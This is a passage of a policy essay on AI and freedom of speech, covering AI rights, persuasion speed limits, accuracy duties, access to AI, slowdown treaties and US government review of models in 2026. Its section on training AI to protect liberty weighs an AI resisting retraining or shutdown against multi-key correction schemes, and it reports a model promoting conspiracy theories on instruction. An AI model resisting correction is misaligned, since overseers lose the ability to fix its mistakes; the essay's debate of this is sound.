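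On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both decisions stand for now.

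### AI systems as rights-holders

None of these cases depended on whether Claude or a Character.AI chatbot had rights of its own. A speaker in a discussion hosted by FIRE, an American free speech organisation, expected all nine Supreme Court justices to say that machines have none. *Of Slop and Swarms* argues that corporations can have speech rights even if AI systems can't, because a corporation channels the decisions of its human shareholders and directors. It adds that courts have denied rights to animals partly because animals can't bear legal duties, and that AI systems can't bear them either.

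That could change if AI systems came to have interests that matter morally. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2021 essay *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that some digital minds might have much stronger claims than people do. They could be cheap to run, think very fast, and perhaps experience far more intense happiness than any human brain allows. They could also be copied easily, so they might soon outnumber people. Shulman and Bostrom look for arrangements in which both could do well. If the economy grew enough, people could be better off than they are now even if digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and people only 0.01%. In an economy 100,000 times as large as today's, people's share would be ten times the size of today's entire economy.

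In their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights on different grounds, namely that such rights would make people safer. They model people and misaligned AI systems as two sides that each fear an attack. Suppose that leaving each other alone is worth 3 to each side and open conflict is worth 1, while a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could trade for years, and peace might be worth 10 to each, so neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner.

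This proposal doesn't contradict Salib's view that AI output is unprotected, since the proposal concerns a possible future law and his view concerns the present Constitution. It also requires very little freedom of speech. An AI system that can trade has to be able to make offers and give evidence in court, but it doesn't need to campaign in elections.

But keeping those rights separate could be difficult. By 1819, American corporations could defend their contracts and property under the Constitution, and in 1978 the Supreme Court extended political speech rights to them. One current reason for denying AI systems speech rights is that they bear no legal duties, and that reason would no longer apply to systems that could own property and be sued.

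### Equal rights for minds that can be copied

The main objection to giving AI systems the same speech rights as people is that people might keep their right in law but lose its practical effect. Under Shulman and Bostrom's division of resources, people could live well on a tiny share of a vast economy, but human attention doesn't grow with the economy. If someone spends two hours a day on public affairs and AI speakers take up 99.99% of that time, about 0.7 seconds a day is left for other people.

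One reply is that freedom of speech has never guaranteed anyone an audience. Most people who publish an opinion today reach almost nobody, and readers who prefer human writers could still choose them. Liberal societies also don't silence people for being eloquent. But even the best orator is one person with limited time, so an AI system that can run as a million copies would be much harder to avoid. The ability to run many copies is therefore a stronger reason than eloquence to treat AI speakers differently.

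Whether a limit on copies would sacrifice anything important depends on why free speech matters. If a million copies hold the same opinion for the same reasons, people can learn just as much by hearing it from one of them. A limit would then be consistent with Mill's argument about truth, and voters would still hear what they need to. It is harder to reconcile with autonomy, because each copy might be a separate individual with its own interest in speaking. Deutsch, who thinks a true artificial general intelligence would be a person, would presumably be troubled by letting one copy speak for the rest. Giving every copy a vote raises a similar problem, although each vote could be given less weight, which isn't possible with an argument.

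If AI systems held full speech rights, a rule reserving part of public debate for people would be hard to defend under current American law. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about campaign spending, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to increase the relative influence of others, which is what such a rule would do. If AI systems had no speech rights, the rule would still have to overcome objections from listeners and developers, but a court could at least consider whether people needed the reserved space.

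If persuasive AI systems had speech rights, people could find it very hard to withdraw them, because the systems would be free to argue against the change. But if some systems do have interests that matter and nobody is allowed to hear from them, people might mistreat them for years without finding out. A narrower right could reduce that danger by letting an AI system report mistreatment to an independent body and have its evidence published, without letting it campaign through a million copies of itself.

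## What revised rules would have to do, and what they would cost

Some proposed rules for AI in public debate are much broader than a right for AI systems to report mistreatment. Censors have usually said they were protecting the public, so good intentions alone shouldn't be enough to justify a new rule. It should fix a specific failure, such as listeners' inability to spot false claims, while leaving people as free to speak as they were before. It also shouldn't give its enforcers control over what others come to believe.

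The requirement about control is the hardest to meet, because a rule usually outlasts the officials who wrote it. Imagining one's enemies writing the orders, as Barthold advises, is a good way to check whether a rule meets it.

Labels, personhood credentials and adviser models help listeners work out what they are dealing with. Five more ambitious approaches would change how AI systems argue, who controls them, or how fast they improve.

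### Limits on speed and length

An AI that wrote at a human pace lost its whole lead over the coached debaters, so a law could try to impose that pace. It might work like this:

1. The law covers AI systems whose operators have set them up to win people over, whether to a policy, a charity or a brand of car. It doesn't cover a chatbot answering its user's own questions.
2. A covered system may send each person at most 60 words every 90 seconds.
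3. Platforms check this from word counts and message times.
4. A regulator fines operators who exceed the limit.

Nobody has to decide whether a message is true, so the regulator gains little control over opinion. American courts have accepted similar rules for people. In 1949 the Supreme Court let Trenton, New Jersey, keep "loud and raucous" sound trucks off its streets, and in 1989 it let New York control the volume of concerts in Central Park.

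A limit that applied only to political persuasion would be harder to defend in court. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to an Arizona town's sign code, which had different rules for political signs and for signs directing people to a church service. A law that slowed down chatbots arguing about taxes but not chatbots selling cars would also depend on the subject of the speech, so it might not count as content-neutral.

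The limit would also achieve less than the experiment suggests. The slowed AI still moved opinion by about 9.7 points, compared with 13.9 at full speed. An operator could make up the difference by holding 43% more conversations, which costs little if there are enough willing listeners. Lawmakers would therefore have to cap the number of conversations too, and work out which accounts belong to the same operator. A campaign could still ask volunteers to paste in AI-written arguments as their own, and the law couldn't stop this without restricting human speech.

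Hackenburg and colleagues also found that slowing the AI raised participants' ratings of how human their partner seemed by 7.5 points. A speed limit could therefore make undisclosed AI accounts harder to spot.

Listeners would also lose information. People who talked to the slowed AI felt they had learned less, and a word limit removes accurate claims along with inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a rapid stream of claims overwhelms people or leaves them too little time to think of objections. If so, shorter messages might help them judge. But opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of human persuaders, which is some evidence against that possibility.

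The limit makes most sense for unsolicited messages, where the listener loses least. It is a poor fit for someone who has chosen to ask an AI for a thorough case for a policy.

### Duties of accuracy

A speed limit would not help listeners tell which claims are false. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, addressed that problem by proposing a stricter standard for AI systems than for people. Laws against fraud and perjury usually depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to establish for an AI. The paper instead proposed requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as probably false. Evaluators would test systems before release, adjudicators would rule on particular statements afterwards, and the standard could rise as AI improved.

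People would keep their right to be wrong. Mill wanted dissenters to speak even when they were mostly mistaken, and a legal duty of accuracy would frighten many of them into silence. Applied to an AI, the same duty would frighten its developer instead. A company fined for every false answer about vaccines, but not for declining to answer, may train its model to avoid the subject.

Somebody also has to decide what is accurate. In late February 2020, the US Surgeon General told the public that masks were not effective at stopping them from catching the coronavirus. Five weeks later, the government recommended that people wear cloth face coverings. A regulator enforcing the official view in March would have penalised an AI for giving the advice the government gave in April. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda.

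A standard of truth can easily take on a political meaning. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", which covers only federal purchasing, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour. Another president could keep the wording about truth and name a different dogma.

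Some developers have adopted accuracy rules of their own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models told them not to lie, even to be kind, and not to mislead people with technically true statements or selective framing. It made an exception for arguing a side at the user's request. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, told models by default not to deliberately withhold facts that would change a user's understanding.

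These rules go further than most laws about human speech, since they cover paltering (misleading people with true statements). But publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. In Costello's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always promoted conspiracy theories when told to, although the instruction came from the researchers, not from the people the model was misleading.

A narrower legal duty would be safer. It could forbid AI systems to invent sources, quotations and figures, and require them to show where a factual claim comes from. A court could then check whether a cited study exists without ruling on whether a virus escaped from a laboratory. This wouldn't stop an AI from misleading people with carefully chosen facts, but it would address the crudest falsehoods without creating an official truth.

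### Spreading access to AI

Even a completely accurate AI would give its supplier a good deal of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute rely on the same few systems, the companies behind those systems can tilt the outcome by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Equal access for users wouldn't prevent this.

A modest remedy is to keep several suppliers in business. If one company's model won't write arguments against a new airport, campaigners can use another's. A government would also find it harder to pressure ten developers than two. Cheap AI persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, as Hackenburg and colleagues note. But someone who wants an AI to write lies can look for the least careful supplier, so competition partly undermines accuracy duties.

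Michael Dickens, who expects superintelligence to end liberal democracy by default, has considered something more radical. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, distinguishes giving many people their own AI from having the public vote on what a single AI does. He prefers the first, because the second could force everyone to live as the majority wants. His plan has three steps:

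1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
2. Improve AI a little, so that the new generation could not defeat all copies of the previous one combined.
3. Give everyone the new version, and repeat.

A developer that kept a new version for itself would then risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. The more computing power the developer has, the smaller the improvements must be. Suppose, as a simplification, that each side's strength is its computing power multiplied by the quality of its AI. If the developer has a share s of the world's computing power, its new AI has to be (1 − s)/s times as good as the old one to match everyone else combined.

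| Developer's share of computing power | How many times as good its new AI must be |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 (the old version is enough) |

A developer with a tenth of the world's computers could double the quality of its AI without threatening anybody. If it doubled the quality four times in secret, its AI would be 16 times as good and could defeat everyone else. The others would also have to act together to resist it. If only a third of them did, an AI three times as good would be enough to win.

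Dickens gives his own plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around the problem that whoever builds a superintelligence has to choose to share it. To keep improvements small, countries would need a binding agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down a party that broke the rules. A treaty to stop building dangerous AI would need much the same things, so he doesn't see why his plan would be easier.

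He also doubts that the plan would help with misuse. If attacking is easier than defending, a few malicious people with very capable assistants could do catastrophic damage. If only one person in 100 million used such an assistant to try to cause mass death, there would still be 80 attempts among eight billion people. Spreading advanced AI quickly could also produce the weak state that Bullock and colleagues warn about.

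Companies could reduce misuse by keeping the assistants on their own servers, where they can refuse dangerous requests. But the companies could then also change an assistant's instructions or withdraw it from people they dislike. Running the assistants on users' own computers would give users control, but it would also make the safeguards easy to remove.

Even a successful plan would protect only those who have an assistant, and Dickens points out that factory-farmed chickens will not. Dickens also points out that many superintelligent agents with conflicting goals might threaten or fight one another.

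### Training AI to protect liberty

Another approach is to train a superintelligence to refuse illiberal orders. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* sketches how this might happen. While developers are still weak enough to regulate, a law would require them to train their systems to value liberal democracy and to let auditors inspect that training.

Suppose such an AI runs a country's benefits office, and the president orders it to stop paying his critics. It refuses, so he orders engineers to retrain it. If it accepts retraining, he gets his way after a delay. If it resists, it may also resist when a court finds that it has misunderstood the law and orders a correction. Dickens compares this with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that sounded sensible but kept producing results nobody wanted.

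Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But it also tells Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown through deception or sabotage. The second rule lets people correct mistakes, but it also lets whoever controls the training remove the refusal. The refusal still has some value because retraining takes time and leaves evidence, which might give other people a chance to intervene.

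One reader of Dickens's essay suggested first building an AI researcher that accepts correction, then ordering it to design a superintelligence that protects liberty but doesn't accept correction. The reply was that this only moves the problem to the researcher, since people would have to be sure they could trust it.

A compromise is to let people change the AI only if several of them agree, as many constitutions require for amendments. Suppose five institutions vote on proposed changes, and each independently has a 20% chance of approving an illiberal change and a 20% chance of voting against a needed correction.

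| Keys needed | Illiberal changes that get through | Needed corrections that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | Over 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring three keys does fairly well at both preventing illiberal changes and allowing corrections. Requiring all five almost rules out illiberal changes, but it also blocks two-thirds of the corrections. None of these figures holds if one ruler appoints the heads of all five institutions. So this kind of AI can strengthen an existing division of power, but it probably can't replace one.

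Revised rules would also have to settle whose idea of liberty the AI would protect. Germany punishes people for denying the Holocaust, while American courts would strike down such a law. An AI trained to enforce either view worldwide would end a disagreement that liberal countries have so far lived with. Dickens adds that locking in liberal democracy could prevent people from ever adopting a better system.

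### Whether a classical liberal can want AI to govern

An AI that guards people's liberties against their own government is close to being a government itself. Dean Ball, the policy writer who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, finds some of this attractive as a self-described classical liberal. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes his description of the state as "a kind of tragic necessity", something people tolerate because civilisation needs it. Ball thinks AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow new ways of organising society. But his conservative side fears top-down projects to remake the world, including libertarian ones.

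Ball opposes nearly all AI regulation, but he and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, had written a newspaper article supporting guardrails against catastrophic risks. Ball had been defending himself against former allies who supported faster AI development and called him a turncoat.

The essay in Compact, a political magazine, criticises Ball from the other direction. It questions how a classical liberal could be drawn to such a top-down project, and connects his idea with Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Classical liberals usually want governments to leave private industry alone to prevent tyranny. But leading figures in the AI industry say that their products may create a permanent underclass, and many believe they are building an instrument of world government. On this argument, leaving the industry alone could itself lead to tyranny.

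Ball replied that he doesn't think a singleton is likely. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody predicted, often without the consent of the people affected. He thinks the Industrial Revolution turned out well, though a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it.

Compact's argument seems to assume too quickly that AI performing state functions would be one AI running the world. A hundred countries could each automate their own courts and tax offices. But Ball's comparison is weaker than it looks, because industrial states still needed ordinary people, and an AI-run state might not.

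Classical liberals object to power without limits, and replacing officials with software doesn't limit power. A system that can tax and arrest people is a state, even if a private company owns it. If a company runs the police, its customers can't easily leave it as they could other companies. One reader mocked the free-market answer by suggesting that people who disliked being ruled by a computer could stop buying it.

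Some conservatives would be more cautious from the beginning. The American Enterprise Institute, long a defender of free markets, has convened a council on AI made up mostly of socially conservative thinkers. The council draws on the bioethicist Leon Kass's view that ordinary people's instinctive reactions to a new technology are a good starting point for moral reflection. This view gives weight to public unease, although many people once felt the same unease about free speech for heretics.

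### Slowing down

All these reforms take time to design, test and pass into law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If an important AI capability doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold in the three years a law might take to pass. Halving the pace of AI progress would reduce that to eightfold.

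Amodei became more cautious during 2026. In June he wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would revive accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its own dominance. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, but not stop. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, he wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

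OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk agreed with Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. But rivals who agree to hold back their products might break antitrust law. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) also quotes Amodei's argument that not building the technology at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

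Dickens wants major countries to sign a treaty not to build dangerous AI. This would address the worry about authoritarian powers if those powers signed and obeyed it. Inspectors would monitor data centres and track the specialised chips that train large models. If a country cheated, the others would need a way to stop it, perhaps a remote switch that shut down its data centres.

Whoever controlled that switch would have enormous power over countries that depended on AI. They could threaten a rival's hospitals and banks, or shut down the servers of a newspaper they disliked and claim to be enforcing the rules. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone used the switch would make such abuse harder, but it would also help a cheating country's allies protect it.

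Still, a treaty could restrict speech fairly little if it governed machines instead of ideas. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges and have no say in what newspapers print about nuclear power. A treaty on AI could similarly limit how much computing power companies use for training. But a ban on publishing research on how to train AI with less computing power would censor scientists. Governments would be more tempted to add such a ban as better methods let people train dangerous systems on fewer chips.

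A pause would also leave existing problems in place. Today's models can run thousands of accounts and out-argue expert debaters by text. Companies that were ahead when the pause began would stay ahead. The extra time would help only if legislatures used it to settle the rules, and the United States shows how a government can gain power over AI before that happens.

### Government access to models in the United States

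In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The American government then took steps that gave it a growing say over which models the public could use. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describe most of them.

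| 2026 | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| May | Five leading developers let a Commerce Department centre test unreleased models | Voluntary |
| 2 June | An executive order called for a framework for sharing models with the government before release | Voluntary |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access | Binding |
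| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners | Government request |
| 8 July | The government reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release | No published rule |
| August | Officials reportedly finished the framework | Voluntary, text unpublished |
| September | Six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order says that none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

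Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, imposing what the Brennan Center (2026) called a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic could not offer either model again until 1 July. After that, a request from the government was hard to refuse, and OpenAI agreed to one within two weeks.

Critics on both left and right, including the progressive Center for American Progress and the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, call the result licensing in practice. The Foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The legal publication Just Security argued that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to make licensing mandatory, and that the courts would have stopped it from acting without one. But if companies comply with informal requests,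 there may be no order for a court to strike down.

The government had a serious reason to act, since a model that can break into banks and power stations endangers everyone. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it warns that officials could use the same power to restrict open debate. They could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, or accept the Republican Party as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. The think tank does not claim that either has happened. Before the June order, the James Madison Institute had also warned that a government able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions that restrict speech.

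Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House still had not published the framework. Large companies had seen it, but most open-source developers had not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this is unfair to smaller rivals. A month later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

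The government's testing centre became less independent over the same period. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Supporters of the new arrangement say being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

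The September accord relies mainly on its signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that independent board committees will aim to review compliance by the end of January. This gives the state less direct control than licensing does, but companies that choose their own auditors may not choose the toughest ones.

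The American arrangement does reasonably well at repairing a named failure, because advance access could let defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them. It also places no direct limit on what people may say. It does badly on control, because officials can decide without published criteria which models the public gets.

Much of this would be fairly easy to improve. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether the government will review their models. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict dangerous models temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

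One bill already has a useful safeguard against officials blocking a model by never finishing its review. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bipartisan proposal, introduced on 10 November, that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the NSA before release. The agency would have 30 days, plus an optional 30 more, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking or in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. Otherwise, the company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing it. The law would protect speech better if it also barred recommendations about a model's political opinions and let companies challenge the agency's recommendations in court.

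The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that one Democrat is rewriting a bill to require more reporting of safety incidents and to mandate audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A law passed by elected representatives can still be bad, but people can read it, challenge it in court, and vote for someone who promises to repeal it.
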